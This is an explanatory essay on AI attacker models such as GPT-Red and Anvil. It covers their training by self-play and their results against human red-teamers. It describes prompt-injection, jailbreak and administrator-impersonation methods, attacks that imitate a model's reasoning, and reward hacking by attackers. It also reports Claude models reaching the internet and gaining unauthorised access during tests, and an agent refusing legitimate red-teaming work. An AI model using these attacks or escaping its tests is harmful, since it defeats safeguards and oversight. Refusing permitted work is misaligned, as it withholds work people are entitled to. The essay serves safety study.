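# Should we build AI systems whose job is defeating other AIs' safeguards?

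## What an attacker model is, and the argument over building one

Companies that release AI models usually red-team them first, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Until recently, people did most of this work by hand. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published an account of GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other AI models. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Anvil, an agent that searches for ways past Claude's safeguards. Both companies use these systems to fix weaknesses in their own products. But such systems could help anyone who runs them get past safeguards, so people disagree about whether anyone should build them.

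### Safeguards, and the two main ways they fail

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, and a current AI product has several. The oldest is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down certain requests, such as questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. This training is weak on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, when it was protected only by its training.

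Developers therefore add filters, which are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic wrote a list of permitted content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. It then had Claude generate many examples of each and trained its filters on them. With the filters on, 4.4% of the same attacks worked, and the system used about a quarter more computing. A filter can also redirect a request instead of refusing it. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, passes sensitive requests in cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. Filters also block some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Anthropic calls these a "safety margin" in its notes on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and says that it made this margin wider than on earlier models.

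Another safeguard governs whose instructions a model follows. A model takes in text from the company that made it, the developer who built a product on it, the user, and the web pages and emails it opens. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of these sources that developers train models to obey. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. Web pages rank at the bottom, so the model should not follow a command on a web page against the user's wishes.

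A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. One old and harmless example is typing the request in randomly mixed capital letters. Most jailbreaks work on only some requests. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, which makes it far more useful to a criminal. Universal jailbreaks are rare. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a filtered Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 entrants who passed at least one question together spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and one entry met the company's standard for a universal jailbreak.

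Prompt injection works differently. The attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the instructions hijack what the model does. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, use a mild case: text from an outside source directs any AI that reads it to urge the user to exercise daily. A user who wanted a summary of a web page gets a talk about fitness. If the planted text asks instead for the user's private files, the same weakness lets a stranger steal them. The person who types a jailbreak is the attacker, whereas the person using a hijacked assistant is normally the victim and may never notice. (Wallace and colleagues also count a user's attempts to override a developer's instructions, which they call direct prompt injection. The planted kind is indirect.)

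### Prompted, equipped and trained attackers

An attacker model is an AI model or agent built or set up to make another AI model break its rules. The model or product under attack is called the target, or the defender if it trains alongside the attacker. Another model, the judge model, often decides whether an attack succeeded.

Any result from such a system depends on its threat model, a statement of what information the attacker has, what it controls and what its goal is. Wallace and colleagues allow their attacker to alter, for example, one search result or a few unimportant files, and to query the target a limited number of times, but not to tamper with the search tool itself. A result depends just as much on how the testers count successes. The attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt works, and the two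 can differ widely. An attack that succeeds one time in twenty has a 5% success rate by attempts, but with a hundred independent tries at a scenario, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or more than 99%.

The easiest attacker to build is a general model with a prompt that tells it to attack. It writes an attack, and someone sends it to the target. The same model becomes an agent when it has tools and repeated attempts, so that it can read the target's reply, revise and try again. Wallace and colleagues measured how much revising helps by giving one unmodified model the same number of queries to the target, either as independent attempts or with the results of its earlier attempts visible. The attacker that could see its earlier results broke more scenarios, and its lead widened as the number of queries grew. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*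 (2026), Anvil is an agent of this sort that runs many Claude sessions in parallel.

The most expensive option is to train a model for attack, rewarding it when its attacks succeed so that its parameters shift toward what works. GPT-Red was trained this way, starting from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. On one set of prompt-injection scenarios, GPT-Red did best, followed by GPT-5.5 with repeated access to the target, then GPT-5.5 with a single attempt.

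These differences affect who can have an attacker and what a thief could take. Anyone with a capable and compliant model can write a prompt. GPT-Red took roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its recent commercial models, so few organisations could repeat the work, but a thief could copy the parameters that hold the resulting skill. Anvil's strength depends mostly on the Claude model underneath it, so its software alone would be less useful to a thief, but each better general model also makes for a better attacker.

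A model tuned to break into computer networks is not an attacker model, because it defeats software rather than another model's rules. In some of Anvil's tests the forbidden act was itself a hacking task, but Anvil's job was to get the guarded model to carry it out.

A model with its refusals removed will answer dangerous questions itself, but it becomes an attacker only when someone uses it to attack a target. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, worked with a model of this kind, a stripped version of Gemma 4 12B. (Gemma is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters.) Such a model can also help defenders. In its 2025 public test, Anthropic used the answers of an unguarded internal model to judge whether the guarded one had given away too much. OpenAI, by contrast, used an internal "helpful-only" model, one that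 follows instructions without the usual refusals, as an attacker. A serious attacker more or less has to be built on a model like this. When Anthropic left the attacking Claude's own safeguards on, 智东西 reports, they blocked up to 97% of its sessions, most of those at the first request. Building an attacker from a frontier model therefore means running that model without its safeguards, which is itself a risk.

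An ordinary assistant that is only asked to write safety tests is not an attacker model. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how a general model, GPT-4T, brainstormed examples of advice that ChatGPT should not give, and a separately trained model then tried to trick ChatGPT into giving it. Beutel and colleagues point out that goals like GPT-4T's are unlikely to work as attacks, because nobody has tuned them to the target. GPT-4T would have been an attacker if OpenAI had told it to keep rewording its questions until ChatGPT gave in. Whether a model is an attacker therefore depends on the task it is given, and most capable models could be given this one, so a rule that listed forbidden models by name would miss many potential attackers.

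### From 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model test another. According to Beutel and colleagues, Perez's group trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs are scored and the model shifts toward what scores well. A classifier set the score by rating how toxic the target's reply was. Attackers trained this way kept finding one attack that worked and repeating it almost word for word. Attackers that researchers prompted but didn't train produced more varied attacks, which seldom succeeded. Other groups used no attacking model and instead computed strings of text from the target's internal workings. Some strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones, but they didn't look like anything a person would type. In 2023 Ge and colleagues alternated rounds of attack with rounds of training the target on the results, an early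 form of what OpenAI now does on a much larger scale.

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reduce the repetition. They had a language model generate a long and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for a judge model, such as "does this text urge daily exercise?" They then trained the attacker on those goals, rewarding it for succeeding and for differing in style from its own earlier attempts. Because each goal had its own test of success, the method could also handle indirect prompt injection, where the attacker might want almost anything and a single toxicity score couldn't measure success.

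By 2026, trained attackers had changed mostly in scale and breadth. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier ones for pursuing narrow goals in few settings, and describe GPT-Red's training as the largest documented safety training run on a language model. Less powerful precursors had already supplied attacks for training OpenAI's commercial models from GPT-5.2 on. In February 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a target of developing an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that would match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The company expected the method to rely heavily on automation and had only "moderate confidence" of meeting the target by January 2027, but met it on October 6, 2026.

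### The case for building, and four worries

Neither company sets out its case as a formal argument, but the reasons they give fit together into one with three premises:

1. Machine attackers find weaknesses that people miss.
2. What they find makes deployed models safer.
3. The danger that they add is smaller than this gain.

Time is part of the reason to expect machines to find more. Once a model is on sale, outsiders have weeks or months to look for a way in, while the developer, according to 智东西's account of Anthropic's reasoning, has hours or days to test it before release. Anthropic said it had tested Fable 5 extensively, inside and outside the company, but shortly after the release a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got round its restrictions, SecurityWeek reported.

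The usual way to fix a weakness is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks to learn to resist them. Wallace and colleagues argue that human testers produce too few attacks for this to work well, because the model learns the particular patterns in the collection and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. An attacker model could supply far more attacks, with far more variety. The argument for building one also depends on whether a model trained on those attacks can, at least some of the time, resist kinds of attack it has never met.

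Most of the disagreement is over how the danger compares with the gain. Anthropic cites a long-held view in computer security that defenders gain more than attackers do when researchers find flaws and report them responsibly. The analogy is reasonable but imperfect. A report describes one flaw, which the software's owner can usually patch, but an attacker model finds new flaws on demand. Some of these may be hard to fix, since Anthropic's own scheme for rating jailbreaks allows for some that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to close. In the same document, the company defends reporting vulnerabilities and explains that it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, so it evidently sees a difference between a report and a model that produces attacks.

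The relevant measure is marginal uplift, which is how much more harm someone could do with a tool than with what they could already get. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would rate zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. The more an attacker model finds that nobody else can, the stronger the case for building it, but also the greater the uplift if someone malicious got hold of it.

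Critics can raise four worries, one of which is false successes. An attacker trained on rewards may learn to earn them without finding a real weakness, which is known as reward hacking. For instance, it might edit parts of a test that no real adversary could reach. A developer might then spend its effort on problems that do not exist and count that work as progress.

Another risk is that the attacker's skill may transfer to other targets. Wallace and colleagues wanted GPT-Red to work as a "drop-in" attacker on models and products it had never seen. That ability makes it useful for testing next year's model, but it would also make it useful against another company's model, and perhaps against the systems that developers rely on to watch their own AI.

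Recent incidents support the worry about escape and leakage, though they involved models taking cybersecurity tests, not attacker models as defined here. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. OpenAI had announced a breakout of its own nine days earlier. A model can also leak without doing anything itself, if someone steals it or an employee is careless.

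The last risk is misuse. People could steal an attacker model, abuse access they were given, or use attacks it has found without having the model itself. OpenAI raised a related concern in 2024, warning that exposing a little-known jailbreak "could accelerate bad actors' misuse of the models".

The following sections examine each premise and then each worry, starting with how developers train an attacker model.

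## How an attacker model is trained

GPT-Red is the clearest example because Wallace and colleagues describe its training step by step. They used self-play, in which attacker and defender models improve by competing with each other. Both models learn by reinforcement learning, in which each attempt earns a score called a reward. Once the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards, so the attacker has to find another. The defender then trains against the new attack.

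### One round of self-play

Training repeats one short contest many times. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for slides about the electric bicycle market, and the assistant will work from a folder of downloaded market reports.

A round starts when the training software picks a task like this one and a defender to carry it out. The software then chooses the place that the attacker may edit, here one of the reports, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the assistant send a simulated password to an outside server, run a program from an unknown source or delete a folder. The attacker cannot edit some files, such as the one with the user's standing instructions for the assistant. It typically sees little more than the user's latest message and the original text of the report.

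The attacker then practises, using a terminal where it can write files and run code, and a tool that sends a draft attack to the defender. The software puts the draft into the report, runs the defender, and returns feedback from judge models, sometimes with a full record of what the defender did. Often the attacker also gets the probability that the defender assigned to each word of its reply, which can show whether a failed attack came close. Most outsiders attacking a commercial product would see much less. GPT-Red therefore practises with more information than the rest of its threat model assumes, so its speed at finding an attack is a poor guide to how quickly an outsider would find one.

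When the attacker stops testing or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the software discards the practice runs. The defender then faces the final attack in a fresh run. A model's replies vary from run to run, so if a success is worth 1, an attack that works one time in twenty gets an average reward of 0.05, while one that works four times in five gets 0.8. The attacker therefore benefits from checking that its attack is reliable. In one transcript that Wallace and colleagues published, from a toy task about sorting car brands, GPT-Red wrote a script that sent five variants of an attack to the defender five times each. One variant worked once, and the other four worked every time. GPT-Red submitted one of those four.

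The software first checks that the final attack is valid, using ordinary code and judge models. An attack gets no reward if it is too long for the round or in the wrong format for the place where it will be inserted. These checks are also meant to stop the attacker from cheating, which a later section covers. If the attack passes, the software inserts it into the report and resumes the defender from that point. The defender either continues working on the slides or follows the instructions in the planted text. The software then calculates a reward for each side and updates both models.

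### Why a defender cannot win by refusing everything

The actual rewards differ from one kind of task to another, but a simplified version with ones and zeros shows the logic.

| Outcome of the round | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The attack is invalid | 0 | no score |
| The attack is valid and succeeds | 1 | 0 |
| The defender resists and finishes the task | 0 | 1 |
| The defender resists but abandons the task | 0 | 0 |

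A defender that attempts every task might resist 60% of valid attacks and finish the slides in 90% of the rounds in which it resists. Its average reward would be 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. A second defender refuses to open any report. Nobody can hijack it, so the attack success rate against it is zero, but it never finishes anything, so its average reward is also zero. Training will push the second defender away from refusal and toward doing the work while ignoring the planted instructions.

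If the defender instead earned whatever the attacker failed to earn, the working defender would average 0.6 and the one that refuses everything would average 1. Training would then produce a very safe but useless assistant. In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI applies the same standard to finished models. It says that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack, but it does not count that as useful robustness.

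This protection is weaker in some of GPT-Red's other tasks. In direct prompt injection, where a user's message tries to override the developer's rules, the reward often goes to whichever side wins. Refusing loses if the rule requires some output, such as sorting a text into a fixed format, but wins if the rule is only to keep a PIN secret. In the jailbreak tasks, a judge model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender to lower it, so a flat refusal does well. The defender then has to learn outside the contest that most requests deserve an answer. OpenAI later trained its commercial model GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red's attacks and a wide range of ordinary tasks at the same time.

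An attacker can also get stuck if its opponents are too strong. If it wins 50 rounds out of 100, it can learn by comparing 50 successes with 50 failures. If it wins only one, it has very little to learn from, and if it wins none, every attempt gets the same score, so the training has no basis for preferring one to another. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-RT*, also train an attacker by reinforcement learning and try to ease this shortage of rewards. The graded score in GPT-Red's jailbreak tasks should help too, because a near miss earns some reward. Wallace and colleagues expect each sturdier GPT model to provide better training for the next attacker, which seems right as long as the attacker still wins sometimes.

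### More attempts, more settings and more computing

Wallace and colleagues attribute GPT-Red's strength to jointly scaling the number of attempts it makes while working on an attack, the range of settings it trains in, and the computing used for training.

Even a model not trained to attack does better when it can see its failures and revise, and training teaches it to use those attempts better. With the same number of queries to the defender, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5, the general model it was developed from. It also tended to make more queries. It learned to write short programs that tested many variants at once, which kept it from filling its limited context window. In another toy task, it worked out a secret number by narrowing down the possibilities.

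The range of settings was harder to scale, because realistic tests take a long time to write. OpenAI already had many ordinary work tasks, which it uses to teach its models skills such as searching the web, handling email and writing code. Wallace and colleagues turned these into attack tasks by interrupting the defender partway through a job and letting the attacker edit one thing the defender was about to read. That might be the text of a website, the body of an email, a calendar entry, a file in a software project, or the reply from an outside developer's function. For models that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, it might be a banner advertisement or a block of user comments.

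Besides saving time, converting tasks lets the defender practise resisting attacks in the same kinds of work it will later do for customers. Whenever OpenAI adds a new kind of work to its training, it can also add a new set of attack tasks. A converted task also keeps its original test of whether the job got done. Without that test, the software could not distinguish a defender that resisted the attack and finished the job from one that resisted and gave up, and the argument against blanket refusal would no longer hold.

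Because the software chooses the place and goal of each attack, GPT-Red gets little practice during training at looking over a whole system, finding its weak spot and deciding what is worth stealing, all of which human red-teamers do routinely.

The run used roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent commercial GPT-5 model. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that has learned to predict text into a usable assistant. Wallace and colleagues give only this comparison, with no figure in operations or dollars. The run needed so much computing partly because every practice query runs a defender through part of a real job. A single attack can therefore require many defender runs before the software scores anything, and then two models have to be updated.

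### What the training runs showed

Wallace and colleagues first studied self-play in smaller, controlled experiments. The attacker started from an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender from one of the smaller GPT-5 models. The tasks tested whether the defender would follow a higher-ranked instruction when a lower-ranked message conflicted with it. The attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Crude attacks that told the defender to disregard its instructions appeared early in training, while more elaborate ones, such as text made to look like the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later.

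Training only the defender, against a fixed attacker, would take less compute than training both. To test this option, the team trained defenders against three attackers: a fixed model, the same kind of fixed model with practice queries, and an attacker that was itself learning through self-play. They then measured how well the defenders resisted direct prompt injections in test cases kept out of training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

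The opposite shortcut, training the attacker against a defender that never changes, did worse because the attacker became good at beating only that defender. It was weaker against unfamiliar defenders and more likely to fall back on the same few strategies. Wallace and colleagues report this briefly without publishing the results, so the size of the effect is unknown. To see how this can happen, suppose an attacker has a trick that works 90% of the time on a fixed defender, and it finds a new approach that works 40% of the time. The new approach gets less reward, so training discourages it. If the defender is also learning, it will eventually resist the old trick, say 95% of the time. The new approach then becomes the better choice, and the attacker starts to develop it.

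In preliminary experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when both sides were learning. This repetition had been a problem with trained attackers since 2022. Beutel and colleagues had addressed it by rewarding variety. Wallace's team instead trained attackers against many defenders. Attackers were then rewarded for probing each defender for its particular weakness, especially when the defenders were robust to different kinds of attack.

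Their main evidence comes from an early GPT-Red run against nine defenders. At the end of the run, the team took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the others, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned to study each opponent and tailor its attack. This is plausible, but an unreliable attack can also fail on a second model by chance. The nine defenders were frozen, meaning they did not learn during the run. So if the attacks were tailored, the variety came from having many different opponents and did not require full self-play.

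The team also tested whether an attacker forgets old skills as it learns new ones. They saved copies of both models at intervals during training and ran attackers from each stage against defenders from each stage. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, including the earliest. An attacker that had adapted only to its current opponent would have become worse at breaking the old ones. OpenAI can therefore use one attacker to test a whole family of models, but the newest attacker is probably also the most dangerous one to any older model still in use.

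### Where GPT-Red started, and where it is weak

The full run started from GPT-5.5, so GPT-Red began with all of that model's abilities, such as writing code, reading long documents and planning several steps ahead. During the run, it learned to use them to attack defenders that included past models up to GPT-5.5 itself.

Training a model for a long time on a single goal can weaken its other abilities, so the team mixed in tasks from OpenAI's standard training programme. Wallace and colleagues say they wanted the model to keep following instructions, working interactively in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), and being honest. They do not explain why they chose honesty, but the likely reason is that GPT-Red learns to deceive other models during training, while its operators need it to stay within the limits of a test and tell them truthfully what it did. Unfortunately, the paper includes no measurement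 of GPT-Red's honesty after training, which anyone deciding whether to run such a model would want to see.

GPT-Red had less training on attacks that build up over several turns of conversation, attacks hidden in images, and content-policy jailbreaks, which try to draw out forbidden material such as help with weapons. Wallace and colleagues plan to broaden its training in all three areas.

The gap in jailbreaks matters most for the wider argument. Much of the public worry about AI misuse is that someone will extract dangerous knowledge from a model, but GPT-Red mainly specializes in prompt injection, where the usual harm is a stolen file or a hijacked account. Its successes are good evidence that self-play produces strong prompt-injection attackers, but much weaker evidence that it would produce an equally strong attacker against the filters that guard biological information. Anthropic's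 Anvil has been tested on those filters, but Anthropic built it differently.

### The route without special training

Instead of training an attacker model, a developer can give a general model tools, time and many attempts. Anvil is the leading example. According to 智东西, Anthropic built it on an earlier in-house agent called Investigator Agent, and it relies mainly on Claude's reasoning. Researchers can suggest broad starting strategies. In the cybersecurity tests, more than 84% of sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find out what a filter would let through.

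With this approach, the quality of the tools can make a large difference. Anthropic's best earlier system could take back part of a conversation and try again, but it had no tools for probing the scores a filter gave its requests or for exploring complex strategies. On 124 hacking tasks, with a similar attack budget, the earlier system got the guarded model to complete 75 (60%), while Anvil got it to complete 118 (95%). These figures do not separate the effect of the tools from that of any improvement in the underlying Claude model. Anvil also has an advantage that most real attackers would lack, because it can see the filter's scores, while outsiders normally learn only whether the filter has blocked them.

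Wallace and colleagues compared the two routes more directly. They gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without special training the same ten tasks and the same tools. The aim was to make a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, leak data. Both attackers could carry lessons from one task to the next and choose which task to try next, and each made three separate runs. They progressed at about the same rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Ten tasks is a small set, but the pattern suggests that special training helps mostly against well-defended targets, and that a company that only wants to catch obvious weaknesses could do without it.

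Anvil, the untrained attacker, is also cheaper to keep up to date. Its strength rises with that of the Claude model underneath it, so it can improve with each new Claude without another training run. GPT-Red will stay at GPT-5.5's level of general ability until OpenAI trains a successor.

Skipping attack training works only if the model will already carry out attacks. In Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda, who worked on an agent tested against Meta's Llama Scout model, says he saw the agent refuse to put together legitimate red-teaming work because its underlying model treated the operator's purpose as harmful. Anthropic ran into the same problem on a larger scale when it left the attacking Claude's safeguards on. Training can reward a model for attacking until it stops refusing, but a developer who skips that training has to start from a model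 with its refusals already removed or switched off.

### What each route leaves behind

Training produces a set of parameters. Someone who copied GPT-Red's would need enough hardware to run a model as large as GPT-5.5, which rules out most individuals but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. They could also direct it easily, since Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or general guidance about strategy. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that customers get a model trained to resist attacks and the attacking skill stays inside the company.

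OpenAI also has to guard other attackers besides GPT-Red. It trained a series of weaker attackers first, and some experimental runs produced attackers that specialised in a single class of attack. Each has its own parameters to protect or delete. The runs also left collections of successful attacks, some of which OpenAI now uses to test new models.

The cheaper method involves no specially trained parameters, but the attacker can still learn from experience by keeping a written record of what worked. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes an attacking agent that tracks the success rate of each combination of attacks and reuses the best ones in new areas. Anthropic has built something similar for a test of whether a model will reveal its hidden reasoning. 智东西 describes a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, comparing two versions of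 a filter took three hours instead of about a day.

Such a file is much easier to steal than a model. It is small, and a person can read and use it without special hardware. But it goes out of date as the developer fixes the weaknesses it records, whereas a stolen attacker model can look for new ones. A company therefore has most reason to worry about a stolen file in the weeks before the fixes are in place, and about a stolen attacker model for as long as it remains stronger than the defences it meets.

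The cheaper route also needs a frontier model running without its safeguards, often in many sessions at once. Anyone who gets into an account that can start these sessions could ask the model for dangerous help directly, or build a fairly good attacker by writing a prompt and a few tools, without having to steal Anvil. A company that takes this route therefore has to control every account and access key that can run its general model without safeguards, even though it has no special attacker model to protect.

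## Do machine attackers find weaknesses that people miss?

An attacker model could outdo human testers by finding more weaknesses in the same time, or kinds of weakness that people would not think of. OpenAI and Anthropic have published strong evidence that their attackers work faster than people. The evidence on whether they find new kinds of weakness is more limited, and some of it suggests that people are better at this.

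### The prompt-injection contest, run again

In late 2025, human red-teamers competed to hijack AI models by indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the models read. Wallace and colleagues later reused the contest's scenarios, replacing the contestants' planted text with text written by GPT-Red, an AI attacker, and testing it on the same target, GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red produced working attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

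The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it was not repeating memorised answers. But the two sides worked under different conditions, which probably caused some of the gap.

GPT-5.5, with no attack training and only one attempt that it could not test beforehand, roughly matched the human result of 13%. Either GPT-5.5 is already about as good at this as a skilled human, or 13% is a low estimate of what skilled humans can do, and we can't tell which from this comparison. GPT-5.5 did much better when it could test its drafts on the target, but still not as well as GPT-Red. So part of GPT-Red's lead over people comes from testing its drafts, and the rest from its training.

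Extra tries could also account for some of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of working, thirteen attempts would have about an 84% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.87<sup>13</sup>). Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others, and there is no reason to think the two published figures arose this way. But persistence helps, and software can keep trying much more easily than a person can.

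The feedback probably differed too, since the contestants are unlikely to have seen everything GPT-Red's practice tool can return. GPT-Red had also spent its whole training run attacking OpenAI's models, while the contestants relied on whatever experience they already had.

OpenAI used an internal copy of the contest, without the extra protections on its commercial products. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that success rates in a later test on such a copy are higher than a real attacker would achieve. The target, GPT-5.1, also dates from before OpenAI began training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. People and GPT-Red faced the same model, so its age doesn't make the contest unfair, but GPT-Red's 84% success rate is a poor guide to how often it would break a current product.

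GPT-Red has also broken into a working system outside the laboratory, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace's team gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then asked it to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It managed all three. The attack on the real machine used false data to make a message seem to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonating someone in charge is an old fraud technique, though, and the demonstration included no human team for comparison.

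The strongest candidate for an original discovery by GPT-Red is the class of attack that imitates the defender's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues say that this was new when GPT-Red found it, but they also credit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell with finding it independently at about the same time, so people did not miss it. They also caution that the contest result does not make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it never explored. This is plausible because GPT-Red's training software always chose the place and goal of each attack.

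### Anvil against paid testers

Anthropic's comparisons mostly concern jailbreaks, where GPT-Red had less training. The company turned to automation because its human testers were finding less and less. In January 2026 Anthropic described a newer version of its filters that had undergone more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack had produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unguarded model's. 智东西 describes a bounty on the biology filters in which testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a serious jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. A developer who saw only these results could reasonably conclude that few weaknesses were left.

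Anvil's results suggest that people miss many weaknesses that machine attackers can find. Between April 20 and September 11, 2026, Anthropic ran bounties on its biological-weapons filters, and it then gave its automated system the same eight questions. The system tried each question against three generations of the filters, for 24 pairings in all. In 23 of them it found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission, and in the other it found an equally serious one. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

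The 24 pairings are not independent tests, because a jailbreak that works on one generation of a filter may well work on the next. The human effort was also modest, at 430 hours over seven weeks. That equals about one and a half people working full time, far fewer than a hostile government could hire. Anvil also had the advantage of running parallel sessions and seeing the filters' scores. Anthropic chose the questions, built one of the two competitors and judged the result, which met a target the company had set for itself.

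Volume explains only part of Anvil's lead. According to 智东西, its jailbreaks were also more serious on average after the same number of requests. Anthropic separately compared the two best candidate universal jailbreaks from the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's did more harm both on average and at their worst.

In the cybersecurity tests, the attacker had to get a guarded Claude model to carry out a whole hacking task in a simulated environment, rather than just provide dangerous information, without setting off the filters. In more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests, two outside expert teams found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's 2026 models. Of the 24 pairings of six tasks with four versions of the target, the experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11. Anvil succeeded in all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half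 hours to reach its first success in each.

Anthropic then examined the experts' 11 successes and rejected nine of them. In those nine, the experts had used a helper model with weak or no safeguards to write or run some of the attack code, whereas Anthropic required the guarded model to complete every step. A real criminal would use a helper, so this rule understates what the experts could have achieved. It is still the right rule for judging the safeguards, because a criminal whose helper does the hard part has gained little from the guarded model. Anvil did much better than the experts whether they are credited with 11 successes or two.

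Anthropic also measured how much its safeguards slow an attacker down. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the cost of an attack rose by up to 28 times. On the hardest set, which involves old flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task to get Opus 5 to complete it with the safeguards on. The expert teams sent about 190 requests an hour, so 2,800 messages would take them about 15 hours, and many people would give up well before then. A safeguard that works mainly by making an attack tedious therefore gives much less protection against an automated attacker than against a person.

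In the third comparison, the attacker had to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning, the working it does before it answers, on mathematics, science and programming problems. Anthropic does not show this reasoning to users in full. Human experts needed about 102,200 requests and more than 27 hours to find their first substantial leak, while Anvil found one after 435 requests.

The 235-to-1 ratio in the headline of 智东西's report compares only the first success on each side, so one lucky early hit could change it a great deal. A more reliable figure is the number of target problems, at least 38 of 76, on which Anvil had succeeded by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks on each side were about equally bad, so in this test Anvil found weaknesses sooner and in more places but did not find a more serious one.

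The experts must have used scripts, because they sent 102,200 requests in 27 hours, an average of about one a second. The contest was therefore between people using simple automation and an agent that could read each reply and decide what to try next.

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an automated attack that got past filters that people had fully defeated only once in over 3,700 hours of trying.

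### Which kinds of attack each side found

A machine attacker is more valuable if it finds weaknesses that people would have missed than if it only finds the same ones faster, though speed does matter to a developer with a few days before a release. Anthropic has published some evidence on whether machines find different weaknesses. Its researchers sampled the attack records from the human testers and from Anvil in the biology tests, then had Claude describe the strategies and sort them into groups, which produced 54 groups.

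| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies |
|---|---|
| Both people and Anvil | 30 |
| People only | 18 |
| Anvil only | 6 |

People therefore used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. If Anthropic had relied on Anvil alone, it would have missed a third of the strategies in these samples.

Anvil scored higher on average than people did in 21 of the 30 strategies that both used. The six that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Some of the strategies that Anvil never used may be poor ones, and an attacker that concentrates on what works will have a shorter list. But a weak strategy can become strong when a developer changes the filters, so it is useful to know about it in advance.

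These counts are rough. A strategy missing from a sample may have appeared in the full records, and a different model might have sorted the same attacks into 30 groups or 100. Anvil also had some human help. The researchers' starting suggestions could include spreading a request over several turns of conversation or asking in a foreign language, and human testers have known about both for years. Some of the 30 shared strategies may therefore have come from these suggestions. Running Anvil without suggestions would show how many it finds on its own.

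Overall, the results support a limited form of the first premise. Machine attackers find many specific, serious weaknesses that human testers did not find in the time they had. There is much less evidence that machines think of kinds of attack that people would not.

### Will people fall further behind?

The comparisons so far describe 2026. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) looked for a trend. They formed more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, of many sizes and from several developers, and had each attacker try to jailbreak its target by imitating a human red-teamer. They then compared the success rates with the difference in general ability between the models in each pair.

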